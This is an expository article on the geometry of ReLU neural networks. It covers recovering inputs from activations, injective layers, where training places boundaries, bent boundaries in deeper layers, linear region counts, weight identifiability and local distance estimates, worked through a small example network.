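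A training set also occupies only a few of the cells. A set of 60,000 images can occupy at most 60,000 cells, however many the layer creates. *The Geometry of Machine Learning Models* (Gajer and Ravel, 2025) therefore calculates volumes and shared faces only for cells that contain training data.

### Recovering an input from its activations

Suppose we know the example layer's weights and biases but see only its activations, (8, 2, 1). From the second activation, x − 1 = 2, and from the third, 2 − y = 1, so the input must be (3, 1). The first activation adds no information because the identity already gives z₁ = 6 + 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 8.

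Any two active neurons in this layer determine the input, because no two of its lines are parallel. In the triangle, for example, the activations (1, 0, 0.5) give y = 1.5 from the third neuron and then x = 0 from the first. With one active neuron, we can narrow the input down only to part of a line. At the origin, the activations are (0, 0, 2). The third neuron gives y = 0, but the two zeros show only that x is at most 1, so (−40, 0) would give the same activations.

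All three activations are zero at (−2, 2.5) and throughout its cell, an unbounded wedge with its corner at (−1, 2), so the layer maps the whole wedge to the zero vector. Later layers that receive only these activations produce the same output for every input in the wedge. The ReLU causes this loss of information, since the input could be recovered from the pre-activations (−1, −3, −0.5).

The preimage of an activation vector is the set of all inputs that produce it. *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Carlsson, 2019) describes this set as an intersection of hyperplanes and half-spaces. Each active neuron confines the input to a hyperplane parallel to the neuron's boundary, at a distance that depends on the size of the activation, while each inactive neuron confines it to a half-space.

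In a layer with d inputs, the activations determine the input vector whenever d of the active neurons have linearly independent weight vectors. If only r do, the preimage, which is the set of inputs that produce the same activations, usually has d − r dimensions. *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* derives the corresponding dimensions for layers with as many neurons as inputs, where each additional positive activation removes one dimension from the preimage.

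Inactive neurons alone can occasionally locate an input. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are both zero only at x = 0. Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) show in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* that this requires more boundaries to meet at one point than general position allows, so they consider it very unlikely unless someone designs the layer that way.

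More often, inactive neurons limit the size of the preimage. If we reverse the signs of the weights and biases of the first and third neurons in the example, the three lines stay where they are, but the region where all three neurons are inactive changes from the wedge to the triangle. An output of (0, 0, 0) then means that the input lies in the triangle, which has an area of 1.5. Behrmann and colleagues give a test for whether a preimage is bounded. If no neuron is active, the preimage is bounded when every open half-space whose boundary passes through the origin contains at least one of the weight vectors. If some neurons are active, the same test applies within the directions that the active neurons leave undetermined.

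The pattern and the sizes of the activations give different information. The pattern (+, −, +) places the input in the triangle, and the sizes 1 and 0.5 give its position there. *Geometric Approaches to Increase the Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* describes a layer's output as a set of coordinates relative to several hyperplanes. That description fits cells where enough neurons are active, but in the wedge the pattern is the only information available. Adding neurons helps in both respects, since more hyperplanes usually make the cells smaller and make it more likely that enough neurons are active at a given input.

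Even when the activations determine the input, small errors in them can cause large errors in the recovered input. For example, if two active neurons have pre-activations x and x + 0.01y, subtracting the first from the second and multiplying by 100 gives y, but an error of 0.01 in either activation changes the result by 1. Behrmann and colleagues point out that ReLU can create this problem by switching off the one neuron whose weight vector points in a different direction from the rest.

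They also tested recovery on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, using a trained network with 3,500 neurons in its first hidden layer. They expected test images that activated at least 784 of these neurons to have a single-point preimage. With between 723 and 784 active neurons, some preimages were bounded and others were not. With fewer than 723, all were unbounded. Preimages were bounded only when the active neurons already restricted the image so tightly that the remaining changes were imperceptible.

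A narrower layer loses much more. In a network with 100 neurons in its first layer, Behrmann and colleagues altered an image of a 3 to look like a 6 and like a 4 without changing any of the layer's activations. Even if all 100 neurons are active, the image can still vary in at least 684 dimensions without changing their activations. The activations alone therefore can't rule out such an altered image. This doesn't mean that the network confuses ordinary 3s with ordinary 6s, because the altered images were constructed to keep the activations the same.

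### Layers that keep every input distinct

A layer is injective if no two inputs give the same activations. Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020) prove in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* that a layer without biases is injective on the whole input space exactly when the weight vectors of the active neurons span the space at every input, meaning that d of them are linearly independent. Here, a neuron with a pre-activation of exactly zero counts as active.

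An injective ReLU layer with d input dimensions needs at least 2d neurons. Haider, Ehler and Balazs (2024), in *Injectivity of ReLU layers*, prove this for any biases by comparing two inputs that lie far from the origin in opposite directions. Far enough out, the biases no longer affect any signs, so a neuron that is active at one input is inactive at the other. Injectivity requires at least d active neurons at each input, and the two sets don't overlap, so the layer needs at least 2d. The example layer has three neurons and two input dimensions, so some inputs would share the same activations whatever its weights.

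Puthawala and colleagues show that an injective layer with exactly 2d neurons and no biases must consist of d pairs of neurons whose weight vectors point in opposite directions but may differ in length. Each pair preserves the sign and size of a pre-activation along one of d independent directions.

Their rule for layers with biases seems to be wrong in one direction, because a layer can be injective even if removing its biases and the neurons whose biases are negative would make it non-injective. For example, the pair ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − x) distinguishes every value of x, but removing the first neuron, whose bias is −1, would leave one that can't. The pair is ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) with the origin moved, which can't affect whether inputs stay distinct. The condition that Haider and colleagues use avoids this problem because it uses the neurons' actual biases to determine which are active.

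Fewer neurons can be enough if the inputs are confined to part of the space. Haider and colleagues give an example with three neurons on a disc of radius 1. The weight vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, and each bias is ½ in the notation used here. Each neuron's boundary cuts off a cap of the disc where that neuron is inactive. The three caps touch at the rim but don't overlap, so at least two neurons are active everywhere inside the disc. With any smaller shared bias, the caps would overlap and some inputs would have only one active neuron.

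Layers with random weights need more neurons than the minimum. If a layer has no biases and draws its weights from a normal distribution, about half of its neurons are active at a typical input, so slightly more than 2d neurons are usually enough at that input. Injectivity requires more because it also depends on inputs where unusually few neurons are active. Puthawala and colleagues prove that, as d grows, the probability of injectivity approaches 0 with up to 3.3d neurons and 1 with at least 10.5d. According to Haider and colleagues, later work lowered the upper figure to 9.091d and conjectured that the transition happens at about 6.698d, or about 5,250 neurons for images of 784 pixels. Training changes the weights, so these figures describe a layer more reliably before training than after.

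### Where training puts the hyperplanes

Nothing so far restricts where the boundaries lie. Pilanci (2024), in *From Complexity to Clarity*, argues that the best boundaries pass through training points. In Pilanci's account, an optimal ReLU neuron computes the signed distance from an input to the affine hull of a few special training points, replaces negative distances with 0, and multiplies the result by a scale factor. The affine hull of a set of points is the smallest flat set containing them, such as the line through two points or the plane through three.

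The example's first neuron would fit this description if (−1, 2) and (3, −1) were training points. Both lie on the line 3x + 4y = 5, so z₁/5 is the signed distance to the line through them. In d dimensions, the boundary of a neuron with a bias would pass through d training points.

The theorem is about a network with one hidden layer that has enough neurons and reaches the lowest possible value of a training objective. The objective adds a penalty on the size of the weights to a standard measure of error. How exact the result is depends on the penalty and the data:

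- With a single input, there is always an optimal network whose boundaries are all at training points. Other optimal networks may have boundaries elsewhere.
- With an ℓ1 penalty, which is based on the absolute values of the weights, and no biases, the result is exact in any dimension. The boundaries pass through the origin and d − 1 other points, but some of these may be unit points on the coordinate axes instead of training data.
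- With weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights, the result is only approximate, and the data must be well spread out. The network that Pilanci constructs has an objective of at most 1/(1 − ε) times the minimum, where ε measures how much a neuron's weight vector can turn without changing which training points activate it.

We can see where these conditions come from by drawing an arrangement in the space of possible weight vectors. For a neuron without a bias, each training point x defines a hyperplane in this space, the set of weight vectors w where w·x = 0. Within one cell, the same training points activate the neuron, so its activations on the training data are linear functions of w. Pilanci argues that the neurons of an optimal network maximize the size of a certain weighted sum of these activations, subject to a limit on the size of w. The ℓ1 limit has flat faces, and a linear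 function on a flat-sided region reaches its maximum at a corner. At a corner, w lies on several hyperplanes, so the neuron's boundary passes through several training points. The conditions also involve the coordinate axes because the edges of the ℓ1 limit create corners too. Weight decay has a round limit, so the maximum can fall between corners, but if the cells are small, it is still close to one.

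For normally distributed data, Pilanci shows that a number of examples proportional to d/ε⁴ is enough for the approximation to hold. Getting within about 11% of the minimum means setting ε to 0.1, so the guarantee takes on the order of 10,000 examples per dimension. The approximation may hold with less data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Pilanci also extends the results to deeper networks, with a looser bound for weight decay.

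Pilanci presents the result as a challenge to the belief that neurons respond most to inputs they align with, since each neuron outputs zero on its special training points. This resembles Oursland's distance interpretation, but Pilanci's points don't have to form a cluster of similar inputs or belong to the same class. If the training images vary in all 784 pixels, the boundary of a neuron with a bias would pass through 784 of those images.

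The theorem also describes the best possible network, which ordinary training may not find. Pilanci tested how far trained networks fall short of it by "polishing" them. For each first-layer neuron, the procedure finds the training points whose pre-activations are closest to zero and changes the neuron's weights to make those values exactly zero. It then refits the next layer's weights. In a small convolutional network that distinguished airplanes from birds, polishing raised average accuracy on both training and held-out images over five runs. In a small language model that predicted the next character, it improved the predictions when the network had enough neurons.

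Polishing moved the boundaries, so ordinary training had not put them exactly on those points. The improvement is weaker evidence that the new positions are better, because some of it may come from refitting the following layer. Refitting that layer without moving the boundaries would separate the two effects.

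## How later layers bend the boundaries

The boundaries of the first-layer neurons divide input space into cells, and the layer's activations depend on the input differently in each cell. As a result, a second-layer neuron's boundary in input space consists of flat pieces that join at angles.

### Following one boundary through seven cells

The second-layer neuron of the example network has the pre-activation u = ReLU(z₁) − 4 ReLU(z₂) + ReLU(z₃) − 3. The first layer is affine inside each of its cells, so u is too. Where all three first-layer neurons are active, for example,

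u = (3x + 4y − 5) − 4(x − 1) + (2 − y) − 3 = −x + 3y − 2

Crossing the line y = 2 upwards switches the third neuron off. The term 2 − y drops out, which leaves −x + 4y − 4. The same calculation works for every cell.

| First-layer pattern | u in the cell | Where u = 0 in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| (+, +, +) | −x + 3y − 2 | segment from (1, 1) to (4, 2) |
| (+, +, −) | −x + 4y − 4 | ray from (4, 2), up and to the right |
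| (+, −, +) | 3x + 3y − 6 | segment from (0, 2) to (1, 1) |
| (−, +, +) | −4x − y + 3 | ray from (1, −1), down and to the right |
| (+, −, −) | 3x + 4y − 8 | ray from (0, 2), up and to the left |
| (−, −, +) | −y − 1 | ray from (1, −1), to the left |
| (−, −, −) | −3 | nowhere |

The pieces meet at the cell edges because a neuron contributes nothing on its own boundary, so the formulas on the two sides agree there. They form two separate curves. One comes in from the upper left, bends at (0, 2), (1, 1) and (4, 2), and leaves to the right. The other follows the line y = −1 from the left and turns downwards at (1, −1). The value of u is positive above the first curve and below the second, and negative in the band between them. The inputs that activate this neuron therefore form two regions that don't touch, unlike a half-space, which is a single connected region.

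Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, call such a boundary a bent hyperplane and note that it can be disconnected. The network in their illustration has the same shape as the example, but its second-layer boundary closes into a ring of six segments.

We can also picture the bending in activation space. The first layer folds the input plane into a surface of flat facets in three dimensions, and the neuron's hyperplane slices through it. Unfolding the surface turns the straight slice into a bent line. The first layer maps the whole inactive wedge to (0, 0, 0), which the hyperplane misses, so the boundary has no piece in that wedge.

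The weights determine how sharply the boundary bends. As an input crosses x = 1 to the right near (1, 1), the gradient of u changes from (3, 3) to (−1, 3). The difference, (−4, 0), is the second neuron's weight vector, (1, 0), multiplied by the weight −4 that u gives to that neuron. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that, in general, the later neuron's gradient changes by a multiple of the vector at right angles to the earlier boundary, because only one neuron switches at such a crossing. The later boundary is at right angles to this gradient, so it bends at the crossing except by coincidence, for example if the connecting weight is exactly zero.

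Boundaries in every deeper layer bend in the same way. For example, a third-layer neuron's boundary is flat inside each region that the first two layers create, and bends where it crosses those layers' boundaries. Boundaries of neurons in the same layer cross without bending each other, because neither neuron takes the other's activation as input.

### The polyhedral complex

The boundary of u cuts six of the seven first-layer regions in two, which raises the total to 13. A fourth line in the first layer would have added at most four.

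These 13 regions, together with their 19 edges and 7 corners, form a polyhedral complex, which is a collection of flat-sided pieces of different dimensions. Every face of a piece also belongs to the collection, and any two pieces that touch meet in a face of both. Each region has its own activation pattern, now with four signs, and every pre-activation in the network is affine on each region, so the regions are the network's linear regions.

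In a single layer, the number of signs that differ between two regions equals the number of boundaries on the shortest route between them. Gaines and Bi point out that this fails in deeper networks, because a route may have to cross a bent boundary more than once. For example, the patterns at (0, −2) and (0.5, 1.8) differ only in the sign of z₁, since u is positive at both. But these inputs lie on opposite sides of the band where u is negative, so any route between them crosses the boundary of z₁ and also crosses the boundary of u twice.

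The complex also contains boundaries that have no effect on the output. Suppose the network outputs ReLU(u). The output is zero throughout the band, which contains part of each of the seven first-layer cells. Those seven parts merge into one piece of the output function, leaving seven pieces in total. The line y = 2 affects the output only between (0, 2) and (4, 2), where u is positive.

A network with one hidden layer can't produce a fold that stops partway. Each of its neurons changes the slope by the same amount along an entire straight line, so no such network, however wide, computes ReLU(u) exactly. In *Toric Geometry of ReLU Neural Networks*, Fu (2025) proves that this is the only obstacle for bias-free networks with rational weights. One hidden layer is enough if the change of slope is constant along the full length of every line or hyperplane that contains a fold. The function max{0,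 x, y}, which Fu builds with two hidden layers, doesn't meet this condition because its three folds all stop at the origin.

### How many regions depth can create

If each new neuron split every existing region, the number of regions would double with every neuron. A sawtooth function from Telgarsky's *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) is the standard example of exponential growth with depth. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) builds it from a "hat" function of one input, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Three ReLU neurons are enough:

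g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½) + 2 ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose we feed the output of g into a second copy of g. As x goes from 0 to ½, g(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy traces a complete hat. As x goes from ½ to 1, g(x) falls back to 0, so the second copy traces the hat again in reverse. The result has two peaks, and each further copy doubles the number.

The doubling comes from neuron boundaries that break into many parts. The middle neuron of each copy switches where its input equals ½. In the first layer this happens only at x = ½, and in the second at x = ¼ and x = ¾. In the tenth layer, the middle neuron's boundary has 512 separate points. *A lattice-based approach to the expressivity of deep ReLU neural networks* (2019) explains the advantage of depth by noting that composing triangle waves multiplies their numbers of pieces, while adding the waves only adds those numbers.

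In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) state that a network can produce a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth using 3n + 4 neurons, so 34 neurons can produce 1,024 teeth. This function has 2,047 corners between 0 and 1. A network with one hidden layer would need at least 2,047 neurons to match it, since each neuron can add only one corner.

A weighted sum of sawtooths can also approximate x² between 0 and 1. The bound in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* implies that a network of depth 11 and width 5 can keep the error below one millionth.

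But the sawtooth is fragile. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases, most of the linear pieces disappeared. The doubling depends on each copy's input covering the full range from 0 to 1. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that if we multiply the hat's height by a factor a of at most ½, the output never rises above ½, so the middle neuron in the next layer never switches. Stacking L copies then gives a single hat of height a(2a)ᴸ⁻¹.

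A full-height sawtooth also has to be steep. Its slope doubles with every copy and reaches 1,024 after ten. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* proves that depth has no advantage for this function if we measure a network by the size of its weights, using a norm the paper defines, instead of by its number of neurons.

### How many regions networks have in practice

Hanin and Rolnick prove that, in a randomly initialized network, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the segment's length and to the total number of neurons. Arranging the same neurons in more layers therefore doesn't make the average number of regions grow exponentially.

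In their explanation, sensible initialization keeps the slope of a neuron's pre-activation along the line moderate, so over a limited distance the pre-activation can't swing up and down through a wide range many times. If the biases are also spread out, a typical neuron's pre-activation crosses zero only a few times, and each crossing adds one region. This limit doesn't apply to the sawtooth because its slope grows exponentially with depth.

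To test whether training changes the number of regions, Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST. In each of six runs, they counted the regions along 100 lines, each passing through the origin and a random training image. Before training, there was about one region per neuron. This ratio fell slightly early in training and then recovered, staying close to its initial value throughout. The networks still reached 95–98% accuracy on test images, so they learned the task with far fewer regions than depth makes possible. The theorem doesn't guarantee the same for other trained networks, because training could in principle produce steep slopes or concentrated biases.

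A line can cross few regions even when the total number of regions is very large. Gaines and Bi counted every region in small networks with four inputs, trained to separate three clouds of points. The table shows their average counts for networks with 16 neurons per hidden layer. For comparison, it also shows how many regions the same number of neurons would create in a single layer, calculated from the formula for hyperplanes in general position.

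| Hidden layers | Total neurons | Regions counted | Cells if all neurons were in one layer | Average neighbours per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 7.32 |
| 2 | 32 | 42,243 | 41,449 | 7.72 |
| 3 | 48 | about 223,000 | 213,053 | 7.82 |
| 4 | 64 | about 624,000 | 679,121 | 7.85 |

The deep networks have about as many regions as a single layer with the same number of neurons. With five inputs and four hidden layers, they have about 5.0 million regions, compared with 8.3 million for a single layer. This agrees with what Hanin and Rolnick found along lines, though separating three clouds is easy, so there is little need for more regions.

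### How the regions fit together

Two regions are neighbours if they share a face with one dimension fewer than the input space, which in the plane means an edge. Gaines and Bi prove that the average number of neighbours is at most 2d for a network with d inputs, whatever its depth and width. This holds for all weights except a set with probability zero. Individual regions can still have many more neighbours than the average.

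In the plane, we can prove that regions have at most four neighbours on average by adding the boundaries one at a time. Each edge separates two regions, so with E edges and F regions the average is 2E/F, and we need to show that E is at most 2F. Suppose a new boundary consists of p pieces, each splitting one region. F then rises by p. E rises by p for the new pieces, plus one for every existing edge that the boundary cuts in two. A curve with two free ends has one fewer crossing than pieces, and a closed ring has as many crossings as pieces, so E rises by at most 2p. For example, adding the boundary of u raises F from 7 to 13 and E from 9 to 19, which gives an average of about 2.9 neighbours. Gaines and Bi's proof uses a similar count in any number of dimensions, removing neurons one at a time and working backwards from the last layer.

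They also limit how far apart two regions can be. In a network with ℓ hidden layers of at most m neurons each, it takes at most (m + 1)^ℓ crossings to get from any region to any other. We can see why by following a straight line between two inputs. The first layer cuts the line into at most m + 1 pieces. On each piece, every second-layer pre-activation is affine and changes sign at most once, so the second layer cuts each piece into at most m + 1 smaller ones, and each later layer does the same. The bound doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions because the argument concerns a single line.

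The bound is very loose in practice. For the four-layer networks in the table, it is 17⁴ = 83,521, while Gaines and Bi estimate the largest distance at about 76. Even that estimate is probably too high, because their method gives 22.5 for a single layer of 16 neurons, where the correct value is 16. A straight line crosses each neuron's hyperplane at most once, and some lines cross all 16.

Gaines and Bi then asked whether regions containing training data are unusual. They trained networks on MNIST, the CIFAR10 collection of small photographs and a table of California house prices. For the image networks, they analysed only the last few layers, whose inputs were 5 and 10 numbers computed by earlier layers. In all three cases, regions containing training data tended to have more than 2d neighbours, and so more than the average region.

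Gaines and Bi do not determine the cause. Part of the effect may have nothing to do with training, because a large region is more likely to contain a data point and probably also tends to have more faces. Repeating the count with untrained networks, or with random points instead of data, would show how much of the effect remains. For CIFAR10 and house prices, they stopped the search, which spreads outwards from a starting region, after 8 million regions, so the regions without data may not be typical of the whole complex.

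Regions containing data were also more often unbounded than other regions in the two image classifiers, but less often in the network that predicted house prices. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier concentrates its boundaries in the gaps between classes, which leaves many data points in the outer regions. A network that predicts a quantity, they suggest, has to follow the data points instead.

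### What the boundaries reveal about the weights

Because the weights determine where a boundary bends, we can sometimes infer the weights from the boundaries. Reordering the neurons within a layer doesn't change a network's outputs, and neither does rescaling a neuron by a positive factor that the next layer cancels. Researchers call a network's weights identifiable if its outputs determine them up to this reordering and rescaling.

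Suppose we can see the boundaries of the example network but don't know its weights. At (1, 1), one boundary runs straight along x = 1 and the other bends, so the bent one belongs to a later layer. Its two pieces are perpendicular to (1, 1) and (−1, 3), so the gradients of u on the two sides are multiples of these vectors. Crossing x = 1 can't change the second component of the gradient, so the gradients must be (3, 3) and (−1, 3), up to a common factor, a difference of (−4, 0). At (0, 2), the same reasoning gives (3, 3) below the line y = 2 and (3, 4) above it, a difference of (0, 1). If we scale the weight vectors of the second and third neurons to length 1, u's weights on those neurons are therefore in the ratio −4 to 1.

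The bends don't show which side of its boundary an earlier neuron is active on. The change of (0, 1) at y = 2 could come from a neuron 2 − y switching off or a neuron y − 2 switching on, with an outgoing weight of 1 in both cases. A reconstruction method that Rolnick and Kording published in 2020 leaves this ambiguity in the last hidden layer. Grillo and Montúfar build on that method and resolve the ambiguity by ruling out weights that happen to cancel exactly.

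The paper's main theorem shows that every network shape with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has an open set of identifiable weight settings, so these settings remain identifiable under small enough changes to the weights. The "most" in the paper's title refers to shapes, not to weight settings. The paper also constructs open sets of settings that are not identifiable, even though no smaller version of the network computes the same function. The example falls outside the theorem because its second layer has only one neuron.

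The main difficulty is that later layers can hide earlier boundaries. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) study networks with two hidden layers and an output layer. They prove that, leaving aside weights with special coincidences, the network's outputs determine a first-layer boundary if some second-layer neuron is positive somewhere on it. In the example, this covers x = 1 and y = 2 but not 3x + 4y = 5, because u never rises above −1.5 on that line and the output ReLU(u) is therefore zero there.

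We can still find the hidden line in this case. The output is −y − 1 below the band on the left and 3x + 3y − 6 in the part of the triangle where u is positive. The formulas differ by 3x + 4y − 5. Since the two regions are on the same side of both visible lines, this difference must come from the remaining neuron.

If we remove the third neuron, the line can no longer be recovered. The second-layer pre-activation becomes ReLU(3x + 4y − 5) − 4 ReLU(x − 1) − 3, which is positive only where 3x + 4y is above 8. Each of the following has exactly the same positive part, so the output after the final ReLU is the same for every input:

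- ReLU(3x + 4y − 6) − 4 ReLU(x − 1) − 2, where the first neuron's boundary has moved to the parallel line 3x + 4y = 6.
- ReLU(−x + 4y − 1) − 4 ReLU(1 − x) − 3, where the first neuron's boundary is −x + 4y = 1 and runs in a different direction.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that when the second layer is a single neuron that hides a boundary, the boundary can both change direction and shift. If the layer has two or more neurons and all of them hide the same boundary, the boundary can still shift, but its direction is fixed.

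For networks with at least two first-layer neurons and no more of them than inputs, they give a complete test. Again leaving aside coincidences, the weights fail to be identifiable only in these cases:

- A second-layer neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it is never active.
- A second-layer neuron has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it is always active and never bends anything.
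- Every second-layer neuron has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, and all their other weights and biases are negative. They then hide that first-layer neuron's boundary, as in the network with the third neuron removed.

All three sign patterns become rare as layers get wider. For networks with ten neurons in each hidden layer and weights drawn uniformly from a ball around zero, Gegenfurtner and colleagues bound the identifiable share between 99.0% and 99.5%. Training could make these sign patterns more or less common. The test also assumes that we know the network's output exactly at every input, including those far from any data, where some boundaries may lie.

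## Measuring distance to a deep neuron's boundary

For a first-layer neuron, dividing the pre-activation by the length of the weight vector gives the input's distance from the neuron's boundary. For a deeper neuron, the same division gives a distance in the activation space of the layer below. In the example network, u has a weight vector of length 4.24 and equals −3 at both (1.5, 0) and (−2, 2.5), so both activation vectors are 0.71 units from the neuron's hyperplane. In the input plane, however, the first input is 1.11 units from the boundary of u and the second is 0.8 units away.

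The distances disagree partly because most points in activation space don't correspond to any input. At the input (−2, 2.5), the activations are (0, 0, 0), and the nearest point on the hyperplane is about (0.17, −0.67, 0.17). No input produces that point, because a ReLU activation is never negative.

### The local distance estimate

Because every pre-activation is affine inside a linear region, we can treat a deep neuron there like a first-layer neuron whose weight vector is the gradient of its pre-activation with respect to the input, written ∇z. This gives the local distance estimate:

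|z| / ‖∇z‖

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, write the gradients of all the neurons in layer k as a product of matrices:

Vₖ = Wₖ Σₖ₋₁ Wₖ₋₁ … Σ₁ W₁

Each W is a layer's weight matrix, with one row per neuron. Each Σ is the mask for a layer's activation pattern, and it sets the rows of inactive neurons to zero. Each row of Vₖ is then the gradient of one neuron in layer k.

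At (3, 1), all three first-layer neurons are active, so

∇u = 1 × (3, 4) − 4 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, −1) = (−1, 3)

The length of this vector is √10 ≈ 3.16. Since u is −2, the estimate is 2/3.16 ≈ 0.63. At (1.5, 0), the first neuron is inactive, so its row contributes nothing and the gradient is (−4, −1). At (−2, 2.5), no row contributes, so the gradient is zero.

### Why the smallest estimate is exact

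The smallest estimate among all the hidden neurons is exactly the input's distance to the edge of its linear region. Croce and colleagues prove this from the fact that the region is an intersection of half-spaces, but we can also prove it by following a path away from the input.

If r is the smallest estimate, counting a neuron with a zero gradient as infinitely far away, then no neuron switches within a distance of r from the input in any direction. Along a straight line from the input, each pre-activation changes at a constant rate of at most ‖∇z‖ per unit of distance until some neuron switches. The first pre-activation to reach zero therefore can't do so before a distance of |z|/‖∇z‖, which is at least r.

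Suppose we move along the gradient of the neuron with the smallest estimate, or against it if that neuron's pre-activation is positive. No neuron switches in fewer than r units, so that neuron's formula stays valid and its pre-activation reaches zero after exactly r units. The edge of the region is therefore r units away.

At (3, 1), the estimates for the three first-layer neurons are 1.6, 2 and 1. The estimate for u, 0.63, is the smallest, so it is exact.

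The proof doesn't cover the other neurons. On the way to a more distant boundary, some nearer neuron may switch and change the gradient.

| Input | u | ∇u | Estimate for u | True distance to the boundary of u | Distance to the edge of the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | −2 | (−1, 3) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| (6, 1) | −5 | (−1, 3) | 1.58 | 1.46 | 1 |
| (1.5, 0) | −3 | (−4, −1) | 0.73 | 1.11 | 0.1 |
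| (−2, 2.5) | −3 | (0, 0) | none | 0.8 | 0.2 |

At (6, 1), the estimate is too large. It places the boundary at (5.5, 2.5), but the third neuron switches off at y = 2, and above that line u = −x + 4y − 4. The boundary bends towards the input there, so its nearest point is 6/√17 ≈ 1.46 units away.

At (1.5, 0), the estimated distance is too small. The estimate places the boundary to the left, at about (0.79, −0.18), but the second neuron switches off at x = 1, and u stops rising to the left of that line. At the predicted point, u is still −0.82. The nearest real boundary point is (1.15, 1.05), in a direction almost at right angles to the predicted one.

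At (−2, 2.5), u is flat, so there is no estimate. But if we move in the direction (3, 4), z₁ rises by 5 per unit from its starting value of −1. It reaches 0 after 0.2 units, which switches the first neuron on. After 0.8 units in total it reaches 3, where u is zero. So a zero gradient doesn't mean that a neuron's boundary is far away.

The true distance is still at least the distance to the edge of the region, and at least |u| divided by the steepest slope u has anywhere. The steepest slope in the example is 5, so the boundary is at least 1 unit from (6, 1) and at least 0.6 units from (−2, 2.5). In a large network, the steepest slope is hard to calculate.

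Hanin and Rolnick state that the smallest estimate is exactly the distance to the nearest kink in the network's output. This can fail because some region edges have no effect on the output. For instance, suppose the example network outputs ReLU(u). The point (−2, 2.5) is 0.2 units from the nearest place where a neuron switches on or off, but the output stays at zero until the boundary of u, 0.8 units away.

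This exception matters little in wide networks. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (Özkan and Hirsch, 2026) shows that a switch in a randomly initialized network fails to produce a kink only if every neuron in some later hidden layer is inactive. A layer of n neurons is entirely inactive with probability 2⁻ⁿ. This happens easily in the example because the second layer has only one neuron.

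### How close the nearest boundary is

Hanin and Rolnick used the formula to measure the distance to the nearest boundary in fully connected networks during training on MNIST. They sampled 10,000 points from a normal distribution that matched the training images' mean and variance at each pixel, and averaged the results over 12 runs. For a network with N neurons, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N. It rose quickly early in training and then fell more slowly. Results were similar for training and test images.

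We can see roughly why the distance to the nearest boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/N by treating each neuron's estimate as a random number. If we draw N numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the smallest is 1/(N + 1) on average. Hanin and Rolnick's proof uses volumes instead. In a randomly initialized network, the total surface area of the boundaries is proportional to N. The points within a small distance ε of a boundary form a layer with a volume of roughly 2ε times the boundary's area. If ε is a small enough multiple of 1/N, these layers fill only part of the space, so a typical input is farther than ε from every boundary. The proof gives a lower bound on the average distance, and this bound is smaller if the gradients are steep or the biases are bunched together.

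For a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, the measured range gives an average distance to the nearest boundary of 0.002 to 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by 0.01 is a longer step than that, but it crosses the nearest boundary only if it goes in roughly the right direction. The distance also varies widely between inputs. In a network with four layers of 16 neurons, it varied over many orders of magnitude.

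A network can be trained to make these distances larger. Croce and colleagues found that the regions in normally trained networks were too small to give useful guarantees about a classifier's answers. They added a penalty for every training point whose nearest boundaries were closer than a chosen distance, and the regions became visibly larger in a two-dimensional slice of MNIST's input space.

In an ordinary large network, the local estimate is guaranteed to be exact only for the neuron with the nearest boundary, and only over a tiny distance. For a typical neuron, many others will switch before the input reaches that neuron's boundary. But the estimate may still be approximately right much farther out, because in a wide network each switch may change the gradient only slightly.

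*Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) provides some evidence for this by testing the estimate on the output of ReLU networks with 10 inputs. For 200 test points that lie between the boundaries of two versions of the classifier, the paper follows the output along its gradient and checks whether the output reaches zero where the estimate predicts. The predictions were typically accurate even for a network with 938 parameters, and they improved for networks with about 14,000 and 6.4 million.

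I expect something similar for a hidden neuron that adds up many earlier neurons, though the paper tests only the output, and on points that were already close to the boundary. When a neuron's estimated distance is large, I think it is safer to search along the gradient for the point where the pre-activation changes sign. That point lies on the boundary, so the distance to it is an upper limit on the neuron's true distance.

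### Local complexity

The nearest boundary is only one of many around an input. Local complexity measures how densely neuron boundaries are packed near an input, and it is usually averaged over a dataset. Researchers calculate it in different ways, which affects what the results mean.

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, count the neurons whose boundaries cut through a small neighbourhood of an input. They choose 25 random perpendicular directions and take a step of length r from the input both ways along each, which gives 50 points. They then count the neurons whose pre-activations don't have the same sign at all 50. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction runs almost parallel to most boundaries, so a neuron's boundary usually has to be much closer to the input than r for the neuron to be counted.

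The count is approximate in later layers, where a bent boundary can cut through the neighbourhood without separating any of the 50 points. Passing through the layers also distorts the neighbourhood. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10, this distortion grew almost exponentially with depth for large neighbourhoods but stayed small when r was 0.014 or less. Most of the experiments used an r of 0.005.

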